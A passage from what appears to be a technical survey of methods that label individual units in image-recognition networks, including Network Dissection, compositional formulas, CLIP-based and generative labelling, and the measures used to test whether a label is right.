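Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, finds these results much less impressive than the claims made about them. He objects that the IoU cut-off of 0.04 is surprisingly low and unexplained. Even the best example units reach an IoU of only about 0.3, which he reads as a match of 30%. In ResNet, the network with the most detectors, only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit, while up to 37 units match "airplane".

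The ceiling on IoU partly answers this. With firing fixed at 0.5% of positions, only concepts that cover between about 0.15% and 1.7% of positions can reach 0.3. An IoU of 0.3 is also a better match than it sounds, because if unit and concept cover equal areas, 46% of each lies inside the other. Bau and colleagues add that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. This is a good reason to trust comparisons between networks, but it gives little support to the claim that a particular unit detects lamps. For a rare concept, a score just above 0.04 is weak evidence, which is easy to miss when the unit is called a "detector". Reporting the IoU together with the share of the unit's firing that falls on the concept would be more informative.

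The unmatched concepts seem less of a problem, because a network that sorts scenes does not need all 1,197 concepts and the method does not rely on each having its own unit. The 37 airplane units are harder to interpret. They might be copies, or they might respond to different views and types of airplane, as the six lamp units in the 2014 study responded to different types of lamp. The score cannot distinguish these possibilities, because Broden has only one label for all airplanes. Freiesleben also requires evidence that the network uses a unit for the concept in its label, and an overlap score cannot provide this.

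### Dependence on the probe set

The labels also depend on which images the researcher uses. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, labelled 123 units of a scene network twice, first with images from ADE20k and then with images from Pascal, two of the collections that make up Broden. Sixty of the units got very different labels. Here are five of them.

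| Unit | Label and IoU with ADE20k | Label and IoU with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant, 0.082 | potted plant, 0.194 |
| 386 | autobus, 0.067 | bus, 0.200 |
| 239 | pool table, 0.069 | horse, 0.171 |
| 384 | washer, 0.043 | bicycle, 0.201 |
| 446 | pool table, 0.193 | tv, 0.086 |

The labels of the first two units changed only in wording, but the others changed in meaning, and every label in the table passes the cut-off. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that such units usually score below 0.04 on the concept from the other collection, which is evidence against unit 239 responding to both pool tables and horses. A unit might instead respond to something that neither label describes, such as the large round parts that both washers and bicycles have.

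The two collections differ widely in content. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images but 0.5% of those from ADE20k. The fixed threshold probably makes this worse. If a unit responds most to dogs and the probe set has hardly any, the threshold drops until the unit fires at 0.5% of positions, and the label then describes what the unit responds to next most strongly. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe images that resemble the network's training data. This is sensible, but a label such as "horse" then means only that the unit detects horses among images of that kind.

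Even with a single collection, a unit's label depends partly on which images happen to be included. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, drew new probe sets from the original one at random, with replacement, and ran Network Dissection on each. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a unit's most frequent label came up in 79.2% of the runs on average.

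They also derived a bound on the error. In the simplest case, each image gets a single yes or no for the unit and another for the concept. If $n$ images have a yes for at least one of them, then with 95% probability the measured IoU differs from the true value by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}}.$$

For $n$ = 1,000 this is 0.043, slightly more than the cut-off. The bound rises to 0.073 if it has to hold for all 1,197 concepts at once, as it should when the method picks the best of them. These are worst-case figures, and actual errors are usually much smaller. Still, the average object appears in only 491 Broden images and the average scene in 38, so scores close to 0.04 are not very reliable.

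### One label for each unit

*CoSy* (2024), a study of how to evaluate unit labels, notes that Network Dissection can only use concepts from the labelled set and gives each unit only one of them. Zhou and colleagues had acknowledged the first limit. A unit that detects "the corner of a room" would go unnoticed because Broden has no such label, and a unit that detects the legs of wooden stools might score too low on "chair" to count. Zhou and colleagues also point out that the method misses concepts that several units represent jointly.

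The second limit affects units such as number 225 in one layer of GoogLeNet, which responds to horses and dogs. Suppose a unit fires at 1,000 positions, half on horses and half on dogs, and each animal covers 2,000 positions. The unit scores 500/2,500 = 0.2 for "horse" and the same for "dog", so the method must assign one of two equally good labels, each wrong for half of the positions where the unit fires. The label "horse or dog" would score 1,000/4,000 = 0.25. Later methods search for such combinations.

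### Transformers and newer networks

Network Dissection requires a grid of activations, which convolutional networks produce. A vision transformer instead produces a list of numbers for each image patch. Yan and colleagues therefore arranged each unit's values by patch position to form one map per unit, then applied Network Dissection as usual.

Researchers have more often switched to methods that need no masks. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) uses CLIP, a network that matches images with text, to rate how well each word in a long list fits each probe image. A unit gets the word whose ratings best match the images that activate it most. Any word can be a label and any images can be the probe set, but the method no longer checks where in the image the unit fires, so a kitchen unit and a stove unit may well end up with the same label. In a transformer trained on ImageNet's object labels, the units that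 seemed easiest to interpret responded to places such as kitchens and highways. This is the reverse of scene networks, which contain object detectors.

Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, applied CLIP-Dissect to all 12 layers of four vision transformers, using about 113,000 images and 20,000 English words. Concepts appeared in much the same order as in convolutional networks, even though transformers lack the small receptive fields that keep a convolutional network's first layers from responding to whole objects. In a transformer, each patch can draw on the entire image from the first layer on. Colours were the largest category in the first layer and had almost vanished by the last, textures were common in the early and middle layers, and objects, plants and animals dominated the late ones. The number of different concepts per layer roughly doubled with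 depth, from below 100, largely because many early units share a label. In the first layer of one model, 19 units were labelled "green".

The order of the layers seems fairly secure, since it also appeared in the ResNet-50 that the researchers labelled for comparison. The study is much weaker evidence of how many units have a clear meaning, because it analysed only units that scored above their layer's average, which left 300 to 350 of 768 in a typical layer. This cutoff would have kept about as many units from a layer of poor matches as from a layer of good ones. Dorszewski and colleagues acknowledge this, and they cite an earlier user study in which 55% to 80% of CLIP-Dissect's labels fitted. In a counterpart to the retraining experiments on AlexNet, the researchers trained three of the transformers further to recognise bird species or types of blood cell. The late layers lost concepts,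 and colours took up a larger share of the labels.

Some recent work does not use labels. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) rates units of VGG-19, ResNet-50 and two vision transformers with the Mechanistic Interpretability Score, an automated measure of how well example images predict a unit's response to new images. This score can identify units that behave consistently, but it does not provide a name for what they respond to.

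Network Dissection's reliability varies widely between networks. In the resampling test by Yan and colleagues, a unit's most frequent label came up in 91.3% of runs for the vision transformer ViT-B/16, more often than for ResNet-50. The figure was 27.8% for ConvNeXt-Base, a convolutional network from 2022, and it took about seven labels per unit to account for 90% of the runs.

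## Labelling a unit with a formula or a sentence

GoogLeNet's unit 225 responds to both horses and dogs, so a one-word label is not enough. Some researchers have kept Network Dissection's masks and score but joined its concepts into formulas such as "horse OR dog". Others have replaced the concept masks with models that connect images with language, which can produce labels such as "grass near animals".

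### Searching for a formula

A formula has a mask, just as a single concept does. The mask for "water OR river" marks every pixel that belongs to either, and the mask for "water AND NOT blue" marks the water pixels that are not blue. IoU can therefore score a formula the same way it scores a single concept. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) used this to extend Network Dissection.

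The difficulty is the number of formulas. Mu and Andreas had 1,105 base concepts. With three ways to attach a new concept (OR, AND, and AND NOT), these give about 12 billion formulas of three concepts, if different orders count separately. Scoring them all takes far too long, so the method uses beam search, which follows up only the most promising formulas:

1. Score every base concept and keep the ten best. These form the beam.
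2. Attach every base concept to each formula in the beam, in each of the three ways. This produces about 33,000 new formulas.
3. Score the new formulas, keep the ten best as the next beam, and go back to step 2 until the formulas reach the maximum length.
4. Use the formula with the highest IoU as the unit's label.

For example, a unit might fire at 100 positions. The labels "water" and "river" never overlap in this data set, and 80 of the positions they cover are blue.

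| Formula | Positions covered | Positions where the unit also fires | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 200 | 60 | 240 | 0.25 |
| river | 60 | 30 | 130 | 0.23 |
| water OR river | 260 | 90 | 270 | 0.33 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 180 | 80 | 200 | 0.40 |

The unit fires at only ten of the 80 blue positions. Excluding them removes ten hits but also 70 misses, so the formula's score rises. The counts are invented, but Mu and Andreas found this formula for a real unit, number 483 in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes.

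### What the formulas describe

That layer has 512 units. Their mean IoU was 0.059 with single concepts and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Longer formulas added little. A formula improved the label of unit 106, which responds to most kinds of sports field. Network Dissection labels it a bullring detector because "bullring" is the single concept that matches it best, with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula includes pitches, baseball fields, tennis courts and other sports grounds, excludes football fields, and reaches 0.17.

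Mu and Andreas inspected the formulas of 128 randomly chosen units and judged that 40 of them (31%) fired for unrelated things. Of the other 88 units, 50 had formulas made of obviously related words, such as several kinds of tower. Ten responded to a special case of a concept, as the non-blue water unit does. The remaining 28 had formulas whose words look unrelated, but the images that activate each unit have something in common. For example, the unit with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" seems to respond to vertical rails, for which the data set has no label. A reader who saw only the formula would probably have put this unit among the 40, so interpreting a formula still requires looking at the images.

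### Using formulas to fool the network

The researchers also asked whether units with better labels are more useful. For each unit, they measured how often the network classified images correctly when the unit fired. This accuracy correlated at 0.31 with the unit's IoU, so IoU accounts for about a tenth of the variation in accuracy between units. The concepts come from what people thought worth labelling in scenes, so it isn't surprising that units matching them tend to fire on scenes the network gets right.

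The correlation reversed to −0.60 in a second network, which decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A clear label therefore doesn't show that a unit performs well. The base concepts were mostly single words, and a unit that a few words describe well is probably relying on a crude shortcut. One such unit fires when the second sentence contains "nobody".

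Formulas can also help people find the network's mistakes. Only one layer of weights separates the scene network's last units from its classes, so Mu and Andreas could look up which units contributed most to each class. The non-blue water unit contributes heavily to "swimming hole". When they made the water in a picture of a swimming hole blue, the network's answer changed to "grotto". A unit that contributes to "clean room" also fires on ice and igloos, and pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the answer to "clean room". They call such pictures copy-paste examples. Adding the igloo changed the answer reliably as long as the igloo wasn't too small, while a similar change from "street" to "fire escape" worked less often.

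These are hand-picked successes, and each edit also changes other units. Still, like the dollar signs that fooled CLIP, they show that a label can be used to predict mistakes on new images. The swimming-hole picture also fooled several other networks trained on the same scenes, which suggests that the mistake comes more from a bias in the photographs than from a peculiarity of one unit. The igloo picture fooled only the network that Mu and Andreas had examined.

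### Long formulas and chance

The rise in mean IoU from 0.059 to 0.099 probably overstates what longer formulas add. A search that allows more concepts can always keep a shorter formula, so its best score on the same images should not fall, and the score can also rise by chance.

Suppose a formula and a unit share $I$ positions and their union has $U$. Attaching a concept with OR adds $n$ new positions, and the unit fires at $k$ of them. The score changes from $I/U$ to $(I+k)/(U+n-k)$, which is an increase whenever

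$$\frac{k}{n-k} > \frac{I}{U}.$$

In the worked search, "river" added 60 positions and the unit fired at 30, so the left side was 1 and the right side 0.25. Real scores are much lower than 0.25. At an IoU of 0.059, adding a concept raises the score if the unit fires at more than about 5.6% of the new positions. If the data set contains ten equally large igloos and the unit fires on 60% of one of them because of a shadow in the snow, it fires at 6% of all igloo positions. Adding "OR igloo" then raises the score, so a single photograph has added a word to the label. The search tries more than a thousand concepts at each step, so some coincidences of this kind are likely.

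The remedy is to search on one half of the images and report the IoU on the other half, where terms that fit only by chance add misses and lower the score. Mu and Andreas reported scores on the images they used for the search, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain on other images. They also found that only 42% of single-word labels belonged to just one unit, compared with 97% of labels with up to three concepts and all labels with up to ten. They interpreted this as specialisation, but with billions of formulas available, two units would rarely get the same one even if the extra terms were noise.

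In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) compared one-word labels with three-concept formulas. The formulas raised the mean IoU from 0.05 to 0.08, but the share of a unit's strongest activations that fell on the labelled positions rose only from 14% to 15%, so the average formula leaves about 85% of them unexplained.

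### Formulas for weaker activations

All the formulas so far describe the highest 0.5% of a unit's values. La Rosa and colleagues instead divided a unit's non-zero activations into five ranges with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby values, and searched for a separate formula for each range. The original search took about an hour per unit for a single range, which was too slow for this. They therefore used the sizes and outlines of the concept masks to quickly calculate an upper bound on each formula's IoU, and computed the exact IoU only for formulas that could still score highest. This reduced the number of exact calculations from about 40,000 per unit to 129 and the time to less than two minutes, while still finding the best formula within the beam.

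These are the averages for the last layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. A "default" label is one the search also produces for untrained networks.

| Activation range | IoU | Share of the activations that fall on the label | Units with a default label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 54% | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 49% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 33% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 25% | 0% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 22% | 0% |

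The least informative labels get the highest scores. A typical default label, "black OR blue OR grey", covers a large part of most photographs, and weak activations also cover large areas. If a range covers a third of all positions and the label covers half, the IoU is 0.25 by chance alone. A score of 0.09 for the strongest activations can therefore be much better evidence than 0.27 for the weakest. Comparing the label with those from an untrained network is a useful check that other methods could adopt. In a DenseNet layer that allows negative values, default labels were most common in the middle range, which contains the values near zero. Activations close to zero, rather than low activations in general, seem to carry little information.

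In the higher ranges, the labels often become more specific. Unit 455 responds to streets in every range, but in narrower settings as its activation rises. Other units respond to unrelated things in different ranges. Unit 368, for example, responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units and judged that only about 15% responded to related things in every range. They admit that such judgements are subjective, but the finding supports the worry that a name based on the top images may not fit a unit's moderate activations.

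### Provably best formulas

Beam search can miss the best formula. Suppose a unit fires at 100 positions and responds to white birds. "Bird" covers 900 positions and shares 90 with the unit, for an IoU of 0.10. "White" covers 2,000 and also shares 90, for an IoU of 0.04. "White AND bird" covers only 100 positions and shares 85, so it would score 0.74. If ten other single concepts score above 0.10, neither "white" nor "bird" enters the beam, and the search never tries the combination.

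*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents a search that always finds the formula with the highest IoU among those built by adding one concept at a time. For each partial formula, the search calculates upper and lower limits on the IoU that its extensions could reach. It discards a partial formula once its upper limit is below a score that another formula is certain to reach. Because the upper limits are never too low, this never removes the best formula.

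With Broden's concepts, beam search had missed the best formula for 9% of the labels in a ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet-161. Many of the better formulas used AND or AND NOT, as in the white-bird example. But the gains were small. Mean IoU rose from 0.073 to 0.077 for the affected ResNet units, and by even less in the other two networks. In some cases the two formulas had the same score. For one unit, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms, although the data set has no such images. The new search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which doesn't exclude ball pits in dining rooms.

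The time it takes to find a formula for a unit depends on how many concepts there are and whether they overlap. These are the average times per unit for formulas of up to three concepts.

| Labelled images | Concepts | Original beam search | Beam search with the new estimates | Guaranteed best formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 25, no overlap | 2.8 s | 0.2 s | 0.1 s |
| ADE20k (general scenes) | 847, no overlap | 450 s | 12 s | 91 s |
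| Broden | 1,198, frequent overlap | 5,929 s | 123 s | 5,768 s |

The faster beam search seems good enough for most purposes. The guarantee of optimality applies to the fit to one set of images, including its chance patterns, so even a provably best formula needs testing on images the search did not use.

### Learning to describe units from people

Formulas can only recombine concepts that someone has already outlined. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which describes a unit with a phrase instead. Its training data covers about 20,000 units from seven networks. For each unit, three people saw the 15 images that activated it most, with the responsible regions highlighted, and described what the regions had in common. A captioning model trained on the resulting set of about 60,000 descriptions estimates $p(d \mid E)$, the probability that a person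 would describe the set of regions $E$ with the phrase $d$. A language model estimates $p(d)$, the probability that a person would use the phrase for any unit.

For a new unit, the captioning model proposes 50 phrases, and MILAN picks the one with the highest value of

$$\log p(d \mid E) - 0.2 \, \log p(d).$$

The second term favours phrases that people seldom use for other units. Say the captioning model gives "green areas" a probability of 0.10 and "grass near animals" 0.06. If people use the first phrase for 5% of all units and the second for 0.05%, the scores are −1.70 and −1.29 (with natural logarithms), so MILAN picks the more specific phrase.

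To test this, the researchers held out one network at a time and compared MILAN's phrases with people's descriptions of its units. On a measure of similarity in meaning, MILAN scored 0.31 to 0.38 on four networks, Network Dissection scored 0.21 to 0.25, and the formulas of Mu and Andreas scored only 0.01 to 0.03. That low score is weaker evidence against the formulas than it seems, because a chain of ANDs and ORs is worded so differently from a person's description, and because the version of Network Dissection in the test had a larger vocabulary.

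MILAN's mistakes are harder to spot than a bad formula because a wrong description can still be fluent. It described brass instruments as noodle dishes, and for some units it described the surroundings instead of the highlighted regions. The descriptions were still useful. They led the researchers to units sensitive to faces in networks trained on images altered to hide faces. They also helped identify units that responded to written text in images, and deleting these units made a classifier more robust to misleading text.

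### Matching activations to a list of words

*CLIP-Dissect* removed the need for people's descriptions. It rates how well a word fits an image by multiplying their embeddings, the lists of numbers that CLIP produces for each. The default word list has the 20,000 most common English words. It averages each unit's activation map to get one number per image, then ranks words higher if they fit the unit's most active images but not images in general, much as MILAN does with phrases. It weights each image by how likely it is to belong to the unit's top set, so there is no sharp cutoff.

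CLIP-Dissect was tested mainly on output units, whose correct label is the name of their class. When both methods chose from Broden's vocabulary, CLIP-Dissect picked exactly the right word for 58% of 267 classes in a scene network, and Network Dissection did so for 44%. In a separate check of 500 randomly chosen units, CLIP-Dissect's labels were a good match for about two thirds. Output units are probably easier to label than most, because the network is trained to make each one respond to a single nameable thing.

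A later method, linear explanations, describes a unit with several weighted concepts. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the methods that use regression on concepts, which finds the weights that best reproduce a unit's activations. A lamp unit might be labelled "3 × lamp + 1 × window". Unlike a logical formula, this label can show that the unit responds more strongly to lamps than to windows.

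SemanticLens, which Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, uses only a unit's top images. It crops each image to the part that mattered to the unit, embeds the crop with CLIP or a similar model, and averages the embeddings. On ImageNet, 30 images were enough for a stable average. SemanticLens then labels the unit with the word from a preset list whose embedding is closest in direction to the average, or leaves it unlabelled if no word is close enough. People can also type a word to find the units closest to it. Dreyer and colleagues used the system to find units tied to misleading cues, and to check whether a melanoma classifier relies on the features that doctors look for. Averaging works less well for units with several meanings. A unit that responds to horses and dogs might be labelled "animal",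 which is too broad.

Things that often appear together are a problem here too. If a unit responds to cartons, and many of its top images show cats in cartons, the label may come out as "cat". Bouanani and colleagues deal with this by finding a counterpart for each top image. The counterpart is the most similar image, according to a model such as CLIP, among those that activate the unit less than average. It might show a cat without a carton. The method then removes from the top image's embedding $\phi^+$ some of what it shares with the counterpart's embedding $\phi^-$:

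$$v = \phi^+ - \gamma \,(\phi^+ \cdot \phi^-)\,\phi^-.$$

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much to remove.

In a simplified case with two entries, carton and cat, let the top image be (0.6, 0.8) and its counterpart (0, 1). Without the correction, "cat" has the higher score. The dot product of the two embeddings is 0.8, so with $\gamma = 1$ the result is (0.6, 0.8) − 0.8 × (0, 1) = (0.6, 0), and "carton" now has the higher score. Real embeddings of related things overlap, so removing everything shared would also remove part of the right concept, and a smaller $\gamma$ can work better. The method also needs suitable counterparts among the probe images, which are missing if every cat in them sits in a carton.

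Bouanani and colleagues found that the correction made labels more specific and more faithful to the units' behaviour, both on everyday photographs and on images of skin lesions. They saw a similar benefit when they gave a visual question-answering model the active images and their counterparts and asked what only the active images contained. The idea of using counterparts comes from an earlier method, FALCON. Only about 20% of single units were clear enough for FALCON to explain, and it was then applied to groups of units.

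### Labels tested on generated images

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods that, unlike those above, create new images to check a label before choosing it. Describe-and-Dissect captions the image crops that activate a unit most, uses a language model to condense the captions into possible labels, and generates images of those labels. MAIA is an agent, a language model that can also handle images and choose its own next steps. It can select example images, generate new ones and edit them to test a guess, for instance by removing a lamp from a photograph and seeing whether the unit still fires. However, the system is large and complicated, and its steps are hard to follow.

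LINE uses a fixed loop with a smaller language model. It starts with ten ImageNet classes, five that activate the unit strongly and five chosen at random. In each round, the language model reads the labels and scores so far and proposes a new label. An image generator makes five pictures of it, and the label's score is the unit's average activation on them. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a more general label based on the best three, and LINE selects the label with the highest score. For one unit, the search began with "pool table", moved to "weightlifting", which activated the unit more strongly, and then tried "physical exercise".

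On average, a quarter of the concepts that LINE found were missing from the standard vocabularies that other methods use. Zaigrajew and colleagues also measured how often a picture generated for a unit's label activates the unit more than an unrelated picture does, where 50% is chance. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the figure was 97% for LINE, 87% for CLIP-Dissect and 85% for Describe-and-Dissect. This test suits LINE, which chooses its labels by the activations that generated pictures produce. In a second test, a separate model rated how well each label fitted existing images, and the ratings were compared with the unit's activations. Describe-and-Dissect did better than LINE on both scene networks, and the correlations were below 0.1 for every method. So LINE seems very good at finding words whose pictures activate a unit, but those words may not describe the unit's behaviour on most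 images.

### Choosing a method

The choice between a formula and a sentence depends first on whether there are masks outlining the concepts in the images. *CoSy* points out that formulas require these masks and work mainly with convolutional units. But anyone can check a formula pixel by pixel, which is not possible with most free-text labels.

La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, used masks from a segmentation model instead of human ones. They gave the model a list of words, it outlined the matching regions in each image, and they then searched for formulas as usual. On a scene network, the two sets of masks gave about the same scores, but their labels for the strongest activations shared only 56% of their concepts. This was partly because of near-synonyms, such as "CD player" and "video player", and partly because of errors, such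 as vertical tanks outlined as arcade machines.

The method helps most in specialised domains. For a classifier of bird species, no suitable human masks were available. Using labelled scenes from ADE20k instead gave one unit the label "pool table" with an IoU of 0.328, which is very high for this field, but the label is of no use to a bird researcher. In a study with 100 participants, labels from the ADE20k scenes scored 1.5 out of 5 for relevance to the task, while labels from the segmentation model, with a word list suited to birds, scored 4.3.

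Vocabulary matters for the free-text methods too. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, CLIP-Dissect's labels for the output units of an ImageNet network scored 0.97 when the word list was the class names, 0.53 with the 20,000 common words and 0.42 with Broden's concepts. A long general list is therefore a poor substitute for one compiled by someone who knows the subject. MILAN and LINE need no list, but their language models can still only produce words they have learned.

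The methods differ greatly in speed. At the speeds measured on Broden, the original beam search would take about 35 days to label a layer of 512 units on one machine, and the faster version with the new estimates would take about 18 hours. CLIP-Dissect labels all units in five layers of a ResNet-50 in four minutes. LINE generates at least 55 pictures for each unit, so it suits a few important units better than a whole network. It makes sense to label every unit with a fast method first, then use formulas or generated images on the important ones.

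A general version of CLIP may not recognise important differences in medical images and other unusual material, such as what distinguishes one skin lesion from another. Bouanani and colleagues used a version made for skin images. Where no such model exists, experts have to outline or describe the concepts themselves.

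## Testing whether a label is right

Each labelling method came with its own test. Bau and colleagues showed crowd workers a unit's top images, Mu and Andreas reported IoU, and Zaigrajew and colleagues generated new pictures. LINE's labels did very well on one test and poorly on another, so a good score means little unless we know what the test measures. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) showed that nearly all such tests have the same form, and checked 18 measures for two simple faults.

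### The pet unit

Every test of this form compares two lists of numbers. One list, $a$, holds the unit's activation on each test image, and the other, $c$, holds how much the label's concept is present in each image. The values in $c$ may come from existing annotations, from the share of raters who see the concept, or from a model such as CLIP. The score is a function $s(a, c)$. Network Dissection also fits this scheme, with one entry per pixel instead of one per image.

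Take a unit that fires only on pets, and six images that show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit's list is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The list for the label "dog" is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), and the list for "animal" is six ones. Three common measures are

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{both}}{\text{unit fires}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{both}}{\text{concept present}}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{\text{both}}{\text{at least one}},$$

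where "both" is the number of images on which the unit fires and the concept is present.

| Label | Images with the concept | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/2 = 1 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/1 = 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| pet | 3 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 |
| animal | 6 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/6 = 0.5 | 3/6 = 0.5 |

Recall is perfect for both "pet" and "animal", so it can't be used to detect a label that is too broad. Precision is perfect for "dog", "cat" and "pet", so it can't be used to detect one that is too narrow. Only IoU is higher for "pet" than for every other label.

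Researchers use the names "precision" and "recall" differently. Recall here means the share of firing inputs that contain the concept, because Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of when the unit fires. Other researchers treat the unit as a detector of the concept, which swaps the two names. In 2014, Zhou and colleagues reported the share of a unit's top 60 images that fit its name. They called this "precision", but it is recall in the sense used here.

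### Two tests for a measure

The pet example suggests a general way to check a measure, which is to damage the correct concept list for a unit and compare the scores. The missing-labels test deletes half of the yes marks at random, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random yes marks until their number doubles, which makes the concept too broad. A sound measure should give the damaged list a lower score in both tests.

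Oikarinen and colleagues ran both tests on real units from vision and language models, and on simulated units that fire exactly when their concept is present. They required a drop of more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units. Here are the results on real units for ten of the measures.

| Measure | Units whose score dropped with missing labels | Units whose score dropped with extra labels | Passes |
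|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | no |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | no |
| Correlation, half of the images from the top | 87.8% | 60.3% | no |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | yes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |

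Only the last five of the 18 passed. F1 combines precision and recall and equals 2·IoU/(1 + IoU), so it ranks labels in the same order as IoU. AUPRC summarises precision and recall over every cutoff for counting a concept as present. Correlation measures how closely the two lists rise and fall together, and cosine similarity does much the same without first subtracting each list's average.

Most of the other measures fail when a concept is rare. Suppose a unit fires on the ten pool tables in a set of 10,000 images and on nothing else. A label that covers these ten images and ten unrelated ones is wrong half the time it applies. Yet its accuracy, the share of images on which unit and label agree, is 9,990/10,000 = 0.999, compared with 1 for the correct label. IoU drops from 1 to 10/20 = 0.5, because it ignores the 9,980 images where the unit doesn't fire and the label doesn't apply. This fault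 matters in practice because many units fire rarely, and sparse autoencoders are designed to produce such units.

Random yes marks may not resemble the mistakes that labelling methods make, so the researchers replaced them with real categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. The same five measures passed, although a few of the failing ones did better. Familiar mistakes also fit the pattern. The label "horse" is too narrow for GoogLeNet's unit 225, which responds to horses and dogs, while "bird" is too broad for a unit that fires only on flying birds.

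Passing both tests is only a minimum requirement. To compare the measures more directly, Oikarinen and colleagues took units whose function they knew, mostly output units, and scored every unit with every label in a list. They then measured how consistently the correct pairs scored highest, on a scale from about 0 for guessing to 1. Correlation reached 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, IoU 0.81 and recall 0.67. Precision reached 0.80, close to IoU, even though it fails the missing-labels test. Failing to detect one kind of wrong label probably matters less when the list has few labels of that kind. Output units may also differ systematically from units in the middle of a network, so the order of the top few measures is less certain than the poor result for recall.

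Correlation probably has the advantage over IoU because it uses the whole range of activations, not just whether the unit fires. Cosine similarity does too, but it changes when a constant is added to every activation. Adding 1 to the pet unit's activations, for example, gives (2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1), and the cosine similarity is then 0.89 for "pet" and 0.95 for "animal", so the wrong label wins. The next layer could cancel the constant, leaving the network's output unchanged, so the label shouldn't depend on it. When the researchers shifted the activations of a bird classifier's concept units in this way, cosine similarity's score on the comparison with known labels fell from about 0.9 to below 0.05, while the other measures' scores stayed the same. Correlation therefore seems the best default when graded activations are available, and IoU when researchers have masks.

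### Raters who see only the top images

Showing people a unit's top images and asking whether the label fits measures recall. The crowd ratings in Network Dissection and most later ones work this way. Labels that are too broad score well on such a test. For example, raters who see only dogs and cats will accept "animal" or "living thing" as readily as "pet".

A label can also match a unit's top images when it names something that merely accompanies the concept. Bouanani and colleagues describe a unit whose top images nearly all contain a spider, so "spider" would pass easily. But generated pictures of spiders did not activate the unit strongly, while pictures of spider webs did. One of the top images was a clue, since it showed a web without a spider.

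Researchers use recall because it requires few ratings. If a unit fires on 500 of 100,000 photographs, recall requires rating at most those 500, while IoU also depends on the other 99,500. Most of these do not contain the concept, so rating a small random sample of them reveals little. A common compromise is to take half of the images from those that activate the unit most and half at random. But this heavily overrepresents the images on which the unit fires, and correlation computed on such a sample fails the extra-labels test.

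Weighting each rating by the number of images it represents avoids the bias. Suppose raters look at 100 of the 500 firing photographs and see a lamp in 80, then look at 100 of the 99,500 others and see a lamp in 2. Each rated photograph represents 5 photographs in the firing group and 995 in the other group. This gives an estimate of about 400 photographs with lamps where the unit fires and 1,990 where it doesn't. Precision is 400/500 = 0.8, but IoU is only 400/(500 + 1,990) = 0.16. Without the weights, the same ratings give an IoU of 80/(100 + 2) = 0.78.

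The corrected figure still depends heavily on two photographs, so it matters which images the raters see. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with importance sampling, which chooses the most informative images more often and then corrects for that choice. The paper reports that this cuts the cost about thirtyfold compared with choosing images at random, so there is much less reason to rate only the top images.

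### Tests on generated images

Another approach produces images of the label instead of asking people about existing ones. In the test that *CoSy* introduced, a text-to-image model draws a set of pictures, typically 50, from the label. The researchers then record the unit's average activation on each picture and on a control set of ordinary photographs, and compute two scores:

- AUC is the share of pairs, each with one generated picture and one photograph, in which the generated picture activates the unit more. Chance is 0.5.
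- Mean activation difference is the unit's average on the generated pictures minus its average on the photographs, divided by the standard deviation across the photographs.

For the output units of four ImageNet networks, the correct class name had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, while randomly chosen names had 0.44 to 0.49. The test can therefore clearly separate correct labels from random ones, at least for units that stand for a nameable class. Generated pictures activated the units slightly more than real photographs of the same class did, but the ranges overlapped widely.

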